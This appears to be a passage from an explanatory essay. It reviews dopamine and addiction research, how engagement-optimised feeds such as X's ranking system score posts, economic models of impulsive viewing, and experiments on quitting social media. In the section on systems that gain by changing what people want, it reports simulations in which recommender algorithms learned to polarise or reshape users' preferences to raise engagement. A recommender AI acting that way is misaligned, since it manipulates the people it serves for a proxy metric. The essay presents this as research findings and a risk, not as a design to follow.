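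In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish proposed a mechanism for drugs. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, so the brain's reward prediction error might stay positive however well a user predicts the drug's effects, and the value of taking it would keep growing. His model implies that rats should keep learning about any new signal that accompanies cocaine. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007. Contrary to the model, rats that had learned that one signal meant cocaine learned little about a second signal added to it. The mechanism would not apply to videos in any case, because they don't raise dopamine chemically.

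### Prediction or pull

Berridge and Robinson have a different explanation, which they call incentive salience. They argue that dopamine makes a signal for reward attract an animal's attention and makes the animal pursue it. This effect is separate from what the signal predicts, so it can grow without any change in what the animal expects or how much it enjoys the reward.

In some experiments, a lever slides into a rat's cage just before food drops into a tray. Some rats go to the tray and wait. Others go to the lever, sniff it and bite it, though this does nothing to bring the food. The lever predicts food equally well for all of them, but only some find the lever itself attractive. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reports that a lever followed by food half the time attracts rats more strongly than one that is always followed by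 food. This could help explain why people might find it harder to leave a feed of good and bad clips than one of steady quality, which the prediction error formula left out. It may also help explain the pull of gambling machines. But the experiments used rats and food, and the same may not be true of people and videos.

The strongest evidence for incentive salience comes from rats that had learned that a signal meant an unpleasantly salty taste. When researchers deprived them of sodium for the first time in their lives, the signal became attractive at once, before the rats had tasted the salt again and found it pleasant. If the rats had stored only the signal's learned value, V, they would have had to taste the salt again before the signal attracted them. Supporters of the learning account can reply that the rats also stored what the signal predicted, and could work out its new value when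 they needed salt.

There is also direct evidence for the learning account. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to switch on rats' dopamine neurons as an expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about a signal they would otherwise have ignored as redundant, as if the reward had been a surprise. Berridge and Robinson's argument that learning doesn't need dopamine rests partly on rats that learned to dislike a drink, and they admitted that they hadn't tested whether such rats could learn to like one. Dopamine may well drive both wanting and learning, but for the worry about fun it matters more that dopamine isn't pleasure in either account.

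### Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and patients often lose interest in things they used to pursue. But they rate the pleasantness of sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do. Doctors treat the disease with drugs that replace or imitate dopamine. According to Robinson and Berridge, up to 45% of patients who take drugs that imitate dopamine may develop strong new urges, sometimes leading to compulsive gambling, shopping, sex or eating. Estimates vary widely, and a 2010 study of 3,090 patients by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found a disorder of this kind in 17% of patients taking these dopamine-imitating drugs and 7% of those not taking them.

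Some patients crave the medicine itself and visit several neurologists to get more of it, though they don't like it more than other patients do. In brain scans of these patients, the more dopamine the medicine released, the more they said they wanted it, but how much they liked it was unrelated to the dopamine release. This is good evidence that wanting and liking are separate, since patients take the medicine to treat their movement problems and not for fun. It doesn't show whether the patients who take up gambling enjoy it.

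Similarly, levodopa, the main drug that replaces dopamine, doesn't raise healthy people's ratings of pleasure, according to Berridge's later review, *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018).

### Addiction as growing desire

Robinson and Berridge first proposed in 1993 that some people become addicted because drugs make their dopamine systems more sensitive, a process they called incentive sensitisation. In susceptible people, repeated doses with breaks between them produce larger and larger releases of dopamine, and the change can last for years after the last dose. Since dopamine drives wanting, the sight of a pipe or a familiar street corner sets off a stronger urge to take the drug, even in somebody who no longer expects to enjoy it much.

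The theory doesn't require pleasure to fall as wanting grows. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, people who became dependent on alcohol reported wanting it more and more while still liking it a lot. Such people might truthfully say at any point that they enjoy a drink, even though their desire for it has grown out of proportion to the enjoyment.

In an experiment by Marian Fischman, cocaine users could press one button for a tiny dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said neither had any effect, and often insisted they had tried the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. A more extreme case involves rats and a metal rod that gives mild shocks. Rats normally touch the rod once or twice, then avoid it. When researchers stimulated a part of the brain called the amygdala each time the rats came near the rod, the rats climbed over a barrier to touch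 it again, though the shocks still hurt.

Other researchers explain addiction differently. George Koob and others think that people mainly take drugs to escape the misery of withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge agree that many do, but note that withdrawal from cocaine is often mild and short, and that people relapse months after it has ended. Some researchers, including Nora Volkow, argue that an addicted person's dopamine system responds too weakly, which dulls pleasure. Robinson and Berridge reply that brain scans take place in unfamiliar settings with no drugs in sight, and that responses are heightened when users can prepare cocaine in their usual way. Researchers also dispute whether heroin and similar drugs depend on dopamine at all. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) answer yes but admit that this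 is controversial.

Robinson and Berridge are judging their own theory in these reviews, so their confidence in it should be treated with some caution. They say it applies only to some people. For instance, 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted. They now think the theory may extend to some compulsive gamblers and binge eaters, whose brains respond unusually strongly to pictures or other reminders of the habit. That evidence is weaker because it doesn't show whether the strong response came before or after the habit.

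### Whether apps "hack dopamine"

Popular accounts of phones often describe each notification as a "dopamine hit", and versions of this claim also appear in academic journals. *Smartphone dependence and its influence on physical and mental health* (2025) describes a pleasant dopamine "rush" from food, sex, new friends and learning, and presents phones as another way to get it. One problem with this is that it assumes dopamine makes these things pleasant.

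The claim also doesn't distinguish bad products from good activities, because people release dopamine when they enjoy things that hardly anyone would call a hack. *Biological principles for music and mental health* (2023) describes scans that linked the chills people feel at favourite moments in music to dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Three friends who finally get through a song together probably release some too. A dopamine measurement alone would not show whether someone had spent the evening with friends or scrolling through a feed.

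Such measurements are also hard to make. *Time-dependent assessment of stimulus-evoked regional dopamine release* (2019), which reports dopamine release after a milkshake, says that researchers can't yet directly detect where and when the human brain releases normal levels of its chemical signals. They usually inject a radioactive tracer that competes with dopamine for the same receptors. If less of the tracer sticks, they infer that more dopamine was present. This method is far too slow to follow a person's response to each clip in a feed.

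In 1998, Matthias Koepp and colleagues published the best-known scan of people using entertainment software, a study of eight men who steered a tank through a video game for money. The change in the scan's tracer was similar to the change after an injection of amphetamine. *Internet and Gaming Addiction* (2012) concludes from this that playing is comparable to taking drugs "from a biochemical level". That conclusion goes much too far, because the men were playing for money, their playing was compared with lying at rest, and a similar change in one measurement doesn't mean that two experiences have similar effects on a person's life.

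Few studies seem to have measured dopamine directly while people use social media or video feeds. In 2021 Andrew Westbrook and colleagues compared people's phone logs with how much dopamine their brains could make. People who used social apps more, relative to other apps, tended to have a lower capacity in one region, but the researchers didn't measure dopamine during use. Other studies record blood flow, which rises in reward regions when people see many likes on their own photographs. *Smartphones and Cognition* (2017) dismissed claims that phones were "rewiring our brains", since no one had followed users over time. Maria Maza and colleagues have since followed 169 American schoolchildren, scanning them repeatedly over three years. They reported in 2023 that children who checked social media most often became more responsive to expected social rewards and punishments, while the others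 became less so. The study couldn't show that checking caused this.

### The music problem

One good experiment supports the view that dopamine is a pleasure chemical. In 2019 Laura Ferreri and colleagues gave 27 people, on separate days, levodopa, a placebo, and risperidone, which blocks dopamine. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased people's enjoyment of music and how often they had chills, and risperidone reduced both. *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder* (2022) takes the result as evidence that dopamine helps cause musical pleasure.

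This fits poorly with a strict split between wanting and liking. One possible explanation is that much of the pleasure of music comes from anticipation. A listener who knows the chorus is coming enjoys the wait, and a drug that strengthens wanting might strengthen that enjoyment. Another is that people asked to rate pleasure may partly report how much they want to hear more. But accepting either explanation weakens the test, because a defender of the split could then explain away almost any increase in reported pleasure.

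A more cautious conclusion is that dopamine isn't needed for the simple pleasure of a sweet taste but may contribute to more complex pleasures, including some that fun theory values. If so, raising somebody's dopamine will sometimes make them want things they don't enjoy and sometimes make a good experience better, and the phrase "dopamine hack" doesn't distinguish between these effects.

### What likes do to posting

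The most careful test of social media as a source of rewards measured behaviour rather than brain activity. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They asked whether people time their posts the way animals time lever presses for rewards.

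In the theory behind their model, acting quickly takes effort, but waiting means missing rewards. In its simplest form, the penalty for effort is C/τ and the loss from waiting is R̄τ, where τ is the time between actions, C is a person's sensitivity to effort and R̄ is the average rate of reward. The sum of the two is lowest when τ = √(C/R̄), so if the average rate of reward quadruples, the best time between actions halves.

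In line with the general pattern, people posted sooner when their recent rate of likes was high than when it was low. The gap between posts was about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter on Instagram and 8% to 18% shorter on the forums. A model in which people learned from likes fitted about 70% of Instagram users better than a model in which likes made no difference.

Popular posts might coincide with busy periods for other reasons, so Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment. They let 176 people post humorous pictures for 25 minutes and controlled how many likes each picture received. People waited about 11% longer between posts when each picture got 0–9 likes than when it got 10–19, so likes had a modest effect on how often people posted.

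Lindström and colleagues say that their findings can't show which brain mechanisms are involved, though the study is sometimes taken to confirm that social media exploits dopamine. They also leave open whether heavy use is addictive. Their model includes rewards but has no separate measure of pleasure, so the results fit both a user who enjoys every like and one who feels driven to collect them. The study also didn't cover watching, which takes up most of an evening on a feed.

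### What the argument needs

The worry about optimising for enjoyment doesn't depend on how much dopamine an app triggers. A song and a slot machine might trigger the same amount, and a harmful product might trigger less than either. The first gap, attraction without enjoyment, requires that wanting can rise while liking stays the same or falls. The rats and the patients with Parkinson's disease show that this can happen, but they don't show whether a video or a chatbot can cause it in a healthy person, or how often.

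Researchers can test whether wanting has grown while enjoyment hasn't without using a brain scanner. For a month, they could ask someone who watches a video feed to rate how much she wants to see the next clip just before some of the clips, and how much she enjoyed it just afterwards. If her ratings for wanting rose over the month and her ratings for enjoyment didn't, the feed would have made her want the clips more without making her enjoy them more, regardless of its effect on her dopamine. Researchers have already tracked attachment and appeal separately in trials with AI companions.

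## How an algorithm trained on engagement learns what holds people

A feed's recommendation algorithm learns mostly from what viewers watch, skip and share, because the company can record all of this without asking them anything. The company could also ask viewers how much they wanted to watch each clip and how much they enjoyed it, but few would keep answering.

### How a feed chooses what to show

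The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its "For You" feed. On 13 August 2026, it added the weights that the feed actually uses, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post by someone who read the code with an AI's help, describes what happens when a user opens the app.

1. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the person follows, and a model picks the others from the rest of the site.
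2. A ranking model called Phoenix makes about sixty predictions for each post, such as the chance that this person will like it, reply to it or report it, and how many seconds they will look at it.
3. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score.
4. It adjusts the scores, for example by marking down an author's second and third posts, and picks 50 posts. Some of these may fail a later check for spam and other problems, and the person sees 35.
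5. Whatever the person does next becomes data for later predictions.

The record Phoenix uses includes likes, replies, time spent, profile visits, blocks and mutes, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. In the version X released in January 2026, Phoenix based its predictions on the last 128 posts a person had engaged with, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. The weights below come from the blog post and a later Social Media Today article.

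| Prediction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copies the link | 20 |
| Replies | 5 |
| Likes the post | 0.5 |
| Each second spent looking | 0.004 |
| Blocks the author | −31 |
| Presses "not interested" | −43 |
| Mutes the author | −59 |
| Reports the post | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that this particular viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post, rather than a count of what other people have done. Reports are so rare that their weight has to be large to make any difference. Some readers of the code divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

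Suppose someone has a 10% chance of liking a post about a neighbour's puppy, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. Counting only those three actions, the post scores 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.08. A post insulting the person's football team has only a 4% chance of a like, but a 3% chance of a reply and a 0.02% chance of a report. It scores 0.02 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.12, so it ranks higher.

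Nothing in this calculation measures whether the person was glad to have seen the post. The "not interested" button comes closest, but only for people who press it. A reply may be a thank-you or an insult, and people may stare at a post for forty seconds in delight or in disbelief. The code reserves a slot in the feed for an occasional survey, but the blog post doesn't list survey answers among the things the algorithm predicts.

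A TikTok document that *The New York Times* described in 2021 gave a formula similar to X's, with terms for likes, comments and playing time. Published weights reveal little about what a feed has learned about people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that two different algorithms trained on the same data usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of data.

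### Two systems sharing one viewer

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform run only to make people happy could serve them as badly as one run for profit, because it would still judge what they want by what they do. They compare it to a party host who refills a guest's empty bowl of crisps without knowing whether the guest loved them or was hoping the host would take the bowl away.

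In their model, two systems share each user. An impulsive system reacts to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise a deliberate system decides whether to stay. It looks ahead to the rest of the session, including the items that impulse will make it sit through. It also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate system's preferences as what the user really wants. The model has four quantities:

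- v is the average value of an item to the deliberate system while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could have done instead in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate system is still interested. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it, which is how the model represents diminishing returns.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive system, so that the user can't stop there. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

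The deliberate system stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the user keeps watching until an item fails to appeal to impulse. This takes p/(1 − p) more items on average, and each one costs W because the user could have been doing something else. The user's expected utility from a session is therefore

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

and the expected number of items is

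1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If the utility would be negative, the deliberate system doesn't open the app.

Suppose an average clip is worth 1.5 to the woman with the video feed while she is interested, and the same time spent on something else is worth 1. She stays interested for ten clips (q = 0.9) and gains 0.5 from each, so she is 5 ahead when her interest ends. She then watches one more clip (p = 0.5) and loses 1. The session lasts 11 clips and leaves her 4 better off.

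| Feed | v | q | p | Clips per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| Harder to stop | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 14 | 5.5 |
| As hard to stop as she will accept | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |

Suppose engineers try two changes to the feed. One makes clips harder to stop watching, perhaps by cutting each one off just before the payoff. The other shows her clips on more subjects she cares about, so she stays interested for 13 clips instead of 10. Each change lengthens her session from 11 clips to 14, but the first lowers her utility from 4 to 1, while the second raises it to 5.5.

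If the engineers keep making the feed harder to stop, her sessions grow to 15 clips and her utility falls to zero. At the next small change, she stops using the app. The engineers would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse, and the length of her sessions would give them no warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing that changes, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a utility of zero.

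Moreishness can also come with value, since a funnier clip may be both harder to leave and better to watch. Suppose each clip's value rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + p. With p at zero, she watches ten clips and gains 5. As p rises, her utility climbs to about 9.7 when p is 0.68 and she watches 12 clips a session, then falls to zero at about 24 clips. Longer sessions are therefore better for her up to 12 clips, but an engineer can't tell from session length when to stop raising p.

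Engagement can mislead even when users don't act on impulse. A series of repair videos might have v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, and a padded version v = 1.2 and q = 0.95. With p at zero, the user watches 10 videos of the original series and gains 5, or watches 20 of the padded version and gains 4. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever the most engaging feed isn't the best one, either it is more moreish than the best feed or, like the padded series, it holds people's interest for longer with less valuable items.

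Utility in this model needn't mean enjoyment, since v can include anything the deliberate system values. So the model covers both a clip that gives her no pleasure and one she enjoys when she would rather be practising with her friends. The sudden drop in value to zero is crude, because the thirteenth clip may still be funny, but Kleinberg and colleagues get similar behaviour when value fades gradually. It is more debatable whether the deliberate system's preferences should always take priority. Someone who sat down to sort receipts and got drawn into an hour of comedy may be glad they followed the impulse.

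### What a platform can learn from session length

A platform can't tell from session length alone whether p, q or v has changed. If its engineers already knew that none of its content was very moreish and that all of it was about equally valuable, they could safely take longer sessions as a sign of happier users. But they would need evidence other than session length to know this.

Engineers could ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the example, the woman wanted ten clips and watched 14. The extra four equal p/(1 − p), so p must be 0.8. Eliminating this excess shouldn't be the only aim, because someone who never opens the app has no unwanted viewing. Engineers could also ask people how satisfied they were and compare short sessions with long ones. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching.

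Design changes provide more clues. A suggested break gives the deliberate system a chance to take over, so if many people leave at breaks, impulse was probably keeping them there. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues admit that such conclusions depend on the designer's understanding of what a break or autoplay does to people, which the designer can't get from the data.

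Showing more options on the screen also makes an impulsive choice more likely. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of appealing to impulse, the deliberate system controls the choice 80% of the time with one thumbnail, but only 33% of the time with five (0.8⁵). More options also help people find something good. In the model, the number of options that maximises engagement is usually, though not always, higher than the number that is best for the user.

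### What engagement misses when nobody is impulsive

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) leave impulse out of their model in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*. A platform recommends two items at a time, and the user picks the better one or does something else. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone, with some random variation. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few people and −1 to everyone else, so that they average zero. If one user in 100 loves a niche item, for instance, it is worth 99 to that user. Doing something else is worth zero on average.

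Engagement measures how often people pick an item, while utility also measures how much the item is worth to them. A fan who values an item at 99 adds one to the engagement count, the same as someone who settles for an item worth 1. If the platform always recommends two popular items, people pick one of them 84% of the time. Besbes and colleagues prove that when fans of niche items are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by never recommending those items, so it never learns who the fans are.

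The alternative is a policy that starts by recommending one popular and one niche item. It updates its estimate of the user's tastes after each choice, and switches to two popular items if the user seems less likely to be a fan than at the start. The loss depends on the platform's discount factor, which is the weight it gives to engagement at the next visit compared with this one.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
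|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A platform that optimises only for immediate engagement loses a tenth of it, because most people dislike the niche item and have only one good option left. A platform that optimises for the long term needs to test each user's tastes only for a while, so the loss almost disappears when spread over hundreds of visits. In simulations where the platform didn't know in advance how much people valued either type of item, Besbes and colleagues again found that it could raise utility a great deal for a minuscule loss of engagement.

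The 54% is an average, and the table's figures match the case in which fans are extremely rare. Almost all of the gain goes to those fans, while everyone else does slightly worse as the platform tests their tastes. Someone with an unusual hobby could therefore benefit a lot, but a typical viewer wouldn't become 50% happier. These users also have no impulsive system, so we can't use the result to estimate how little a platform would have to give up to help someone who can't stop watching.

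### Steering the algorithm by withholding clicks

People who know that a feed learns from their clicks can try to train it by refusing to click. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines how much foresight this takes. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The fan listens longer to the singer, so the platform has an incentive to play those songs.

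In Shirali's model, the deliberate system determines whether a person starts an item, and impulse determines how long they stay with it. The algorithm infers each user's likely type from what they accept. If a singer holds a listener for 20 minutes and calm music holds them for five, the listener has to turn the singer down more than three quarters of the time before calm music produces more listening on average. Each refusal also means giving up some immediate enjoyment.

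If other people's tastes strongly favour the singer, this sacrifice is worthwhile only for a listener who looks far enough ahead. Suppose that calm music is worth B to the listener and the singer is worth A, which is less. The listener should refuse the singer only when planning over more than

B/(B − A)

recommendations. With values of 10 and 5, this comes to two recommendations, which is easy enough. With values of 10 and 9 it rises to ten. Someone with a shorter horizon accepts whatever comes, the algorithm goes on playing the singer, and the loss grows with every recommendation. The burden is heaviest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one, though there is then less to lose each time.

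A button for showing disinterest can help, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. It lets the listener tell the algorithm what they want and still play the singer some of the time. If pressing the button costs c, the horizon needed falls to

(B − Aℓ + c)/(B − A)

where ℓ is how long calm music holds the listener, as a fraction of how long the singer does. With values of 10 and 9, a cost of 0.25 and the same 20 and five minutes, the horizon falls from ten recommendations to eight. If the singer held the listener for ten minutes and calm music for eight, it would fall to about three. So the button does least for people whose temptations hold them longest.

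Real users have a harder task than the users in Shirali's model. He assumes that users know how much each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has an accurate model of their strategy. He cites experiments in which people changed their behaviour to influence later recommendations, but most people have to guess which of their actions count. On X, the weight of −43 for "not interested" applies to a prediction rather than to the press itself, so pressing it helps only if Phoenix learns from it. In Shirali's model, the user's deliberate system also decides before every item, whereas a feed that plays the next clip automatically gives viewers far fewer chances to decide.

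### Systems that gain by changing what people want

In all these models, people's tastes stay the same. If a feed can change those tastes, a system that plans ahead can also increase engagement by making its users easier to engage.

A person might watch 60% of the cooking clips that a feed offers and 50% of the clips about outrageous politicians. Each political clip shown raises the chance that they will watch the next political clip by one percentage point, up to 90%. Cooking clips have no such effect. A system that maximises only the chance that the next clip is watched will always choose cooking, and the person will watch 60 out of 100 clips.

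A system that plans over all 100 clips will choose politics every time. Politics does worse than cooking for the first ten clips, equally well on the eleventh and better after that. By the 21st clip its total has caught up with cooking's, and over the full 100 the person watches about 82. The system can find this plan without any concept of persuasion, just by trying different sequences and keeping those that score well.

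The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that social media algorithms were already changing people to make their clicks more predictable. The direct evidence comes from simulations. Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh trained a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error to maximise reward over time, to recommend political content to simulated users. It consistently learned to polarise them with its early recommendations, which made later recommendations that matched their new views succeed more reliably. Micah Carroll and colleagues reported in 2022 that systems trained over long horizons also shifted simulated users' preferences. The researchers could reduce these shifts and still get engagement by penalising departures from how preferences would have developed without the system's influence.

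A feed like X's could develop this problem even though Phoenix predicts reactions to one post at a time. David Krueger and colleagues showed in 2020 that short-sighted learners can acquire the same behaviour indirectly. In their simulation, an outer process repeatedly copied the best-performing versions of a recommender and discarded the rest. Versions that changed users in ways that improved performance spread, although none of them planned ahead. Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a feed for weeks and keep the one with the most engagement. Some companies also optimise for later engagement directly. In 2019, Google researchers reported testing reinforcement learning on YouTube with a reward that included later engagement as well as the next click.

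In each of these simulations, the researchers wrote the rule by which exposure changes what people want. The results show that a system will exploit such a rule if one exists, but not that real people follow it. Repetition might just as easily bore the person with the political clips. Many changes in taste are also welcome. Someone might be glad that a music service gradually taught them to love opera. To distinguish such a change from manipulation, we would have to ask whether the person approves of it on reflection. We would also have to decide whose standards to use, because the system has already changed the person who answers.

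### Whether people will leave a feed that isn't worth their time

Technology companies reply that they have no incentive to treat people badly, because people would leave. Nick Clegg, then a senior Facebook executive, wrote in 2021 that keeping somebody online for an extra 10 or 20 minutes would be self-defeating if it made them less likely to return. The TikTok document from the same year listed retention, meaning whether people come back, as a goal alongside time spent.

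This reply is partly right in the two-system model, because people do leave, but only when their utility falls below zero. The woman on the feed kept coming back while her utility fell from 4 to 1. If every user were like her, retention would look perfect until nearly all the benefit had gone.

A company learns more from retention when some people have better things to do. Suppose that nine users in ten are like her, with a W of 1, and the tenth has a W of 1.2. On the original feed all ten gain something, and together they watch 110 clips per round of sessions. If the company makes the feed harder to stop, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8, the tenth user leaves. The other nine watch 14 clips each, so total viewing rises to 126 clips despite the lost user. The group's total utility falls from 37.8 to 9.

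If three of the ten users had the better alternative, all three would leave and total viewing would drop to 98 clips, giving the company a reason to undo the change. The reply is therefore strongest where many people have good alternatives. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend tracking the number of users as well as session length, because longer sessions and fewer users together suggest that a feed is becoming harder to stop and worth less to its users. But people with little else to do will stay even if the feed becomes worth much less to them, and leaving becomes less attractive for everyone if rival apps get worse in the same way.

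The model also assumes that people accurately predict how much they will get out of a visit. Someone who expects to watch for ten minutes but stays for two hours may expect ten minutes again the next evening, and so keep returning to a feed that makes her worse off. In that case, optimising for retention would not protect her. The experiments on self-control suggest that this kind of mistake is common, at least with food.

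Rewarding an algorithm for retention also makes it plan further ahead, which has mixed effects. In Besbes and colleagues' model, a platform that plans far ahead can take the time to find out what people really value, but if fans of niche items are rare enough, it has no reason to do so for engagement alone. In the simulations of changing tastes, the algorithm gained from altering people because it planned further ahead. A company that trains its algorithm to bring people back next year therefore needs some way to check whether they return because the feed is good for them or because it has made them into more regular users.

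Companies' experience gives the reply some support. Tom Cunningham and colleagues summarised a workshop of industry and academic experts in 2024. They found strong evidence that ranking by engagement keeps people coming back, and that companies can raise retention further by adding measures of quality and asking people which posts they want to see. So a company that cares about retention has some reason to look beyond clicks. But they also found that changes to ranking seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough to show up in a typical experiment.

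## What experiments, surveys and courts have found about feeds and games

Changing how a feed ranks posts is a mild intervention. Experimenters can go further by paying some people to stop using a platform and comparing them with people who continue. If people are drawn to the platform more than they enjoy it, or if it keeps them from things they care about more, those who stop should be better off on average.

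### Paying people to quit

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for four weeks before the American midterm elections of 2018. They spent less time online, watched more television alone and saw more of their friends and family. They knew less about the news, but their well-being rose slightly. After the four weeks, they used Facebook much less and put a lower price on it than they otherwise would have. They may have expected to miss it more than they did, or they may have lost the habit.

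*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, run with Meta, which owns both platforms, before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered $150 to a random 27% for staying off it for six weeks, and $25 to the rest for staying off it for one. Because both groups were paid to quit for a while, they had similar grounds for guessing what the researchers hoped to find. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

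| Experiment | People analysed | Comparison | Improvement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 1,637 | Four weeks off, against carrying on | 0.09 |
| Facebook, 2020 | 17,802 | Six weeks off, against one | 0.060 |
| Instagram, 2020 | 13,480 | Six weeks off, against one | 0.041 |

These effects are small. An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average, so quitting Facebook did about 22% as much good and quitting Instagram about 15%. The Instagram result is less certain because it falls short of the researchers' threshold for significance after adjusting for the number of outcomes they tested. Women aged 18 to 24 gained more from leaving Instagram (0.11), though the researchers had not planned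 that comparison.

Interpreting these numbers requires knowing what people did with the time they saved. The researchers tracked the phones of about a quarter of the participants. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes a day on their phones overall. Those who left Instagram moved all the time they saved to other apps. So the experiment mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with other apps, and hardly at all with offline activities such as learning a song with friends. If the woman in the earlier example swapped her video feed for two hours on a rival one, her mood might not change, however little she enjoyed either.

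The sample was also unusual. Fewer than 1% of the users Meta invited completed the experiment, which excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to quit. A question about the past month's mood can't distinguish the two gaps, since people might feel better because they had escaped something unpleasant or because they had more time for something else.

### How people feel while using a feed

To find out whether people enjoy what attracts them, researchers have to measure how people feel during or just after use. In an online experiment published in 2014, the psychologists Christina Sagioglou and Tobias Greitemeyer had about 260 people spend 20 minutes on Facebook, browse the rest of the web, or do neither. The Facebook group was in the worst mood afterwards, apparently because they felt they hadn't done anything meaningful. A separate group of about 100 people expected that using Facebook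 would make them feel better.

Katy Tam and Michael Inzlicht found that people make a similar mistake about video, in experiments published in 2024 with over 1,200 participants in total. People expected to be less bored if they could switch between videos or skip ahead. In most of the comparisons, they were more bored when they could switch than when they had to watch one video through. This comes close to explaining the woman's Tuesday. People swipe to escape a dull clip, but swiping may be part of what makes the clips dull.

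Both sets of experiments lasted minutes, and people may not enjoy what a researcher tells them to watch the way they would at home. The experiments still show that people can be wrong about what they are about to enjoy, so the first gap can exist even in someone with perfect self-control.

### How much use people would rather not have

In *Digital addiction* (2026), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song describe a 2020 experiment in which they tried to measure a lack of self-control directly. The 1,933 participants, all American adults, installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some could also use the app to set daily time limits, which took effect the next day.

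Of the people who could set limits, 89% chose to do so. Over 12 weeks their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, compared with people who didn't have the tool. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep it for three more weeks, or about 55 cents per hour of use prevented. Someone who expected to stick to a plan unaided would have no reason to pay for it. People also consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps, so some probably needed limits more than they realised.

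In another part of the experiment, the researchers paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the comparison group, which suggests using the apps is partly a habit.

The researchers fitted a model to both results and estimated that people would use these apps 31% less, or 48 minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the 16% is a direct measurement. The 48 minutes is also an average, and individuals varied widely. Poor self-control added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

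The experiment doesn't show whether people enjoy those 48 minutes. Someone might set a limit because the clips are dull, or because she enjoys them but has an exam. The effects on well-being are weak evidence for the second reason. People who were paid to cut down improved by 0.09 standard deviations overall, mostly because they could concentrate better and were less easily distracted. Any changes in their happiness, satisfaction with life, depression and anxiety were too small to distinguish from chance. The time limits had a smaller overall effect, which was also indistinguishable from chance.

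Allcott and colleagues list several reasons for caution. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread to every platform. The participants were adults with an average age of 34. The researchers guided them through setting limits, which probably increased the effect. Adjusting the sample to resemble American adults made the estimated self-control problem larger.

They also warn against concluding that social media does people more harm than good. They estimate that unwanted use costs Americans about $20 billion a year, while studies of how much people would need to be paid to give up a platform put the value of a single platform at anywhere from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

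### Staying because everyone else does

Those large values come from asking each person to quit alone. Someone who leaves Instagram while all her friends stay may miss parties and jokes, so she will want compensation even if she would be glad to see Instagram disappear. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked over 1,000 American college students about both situations.

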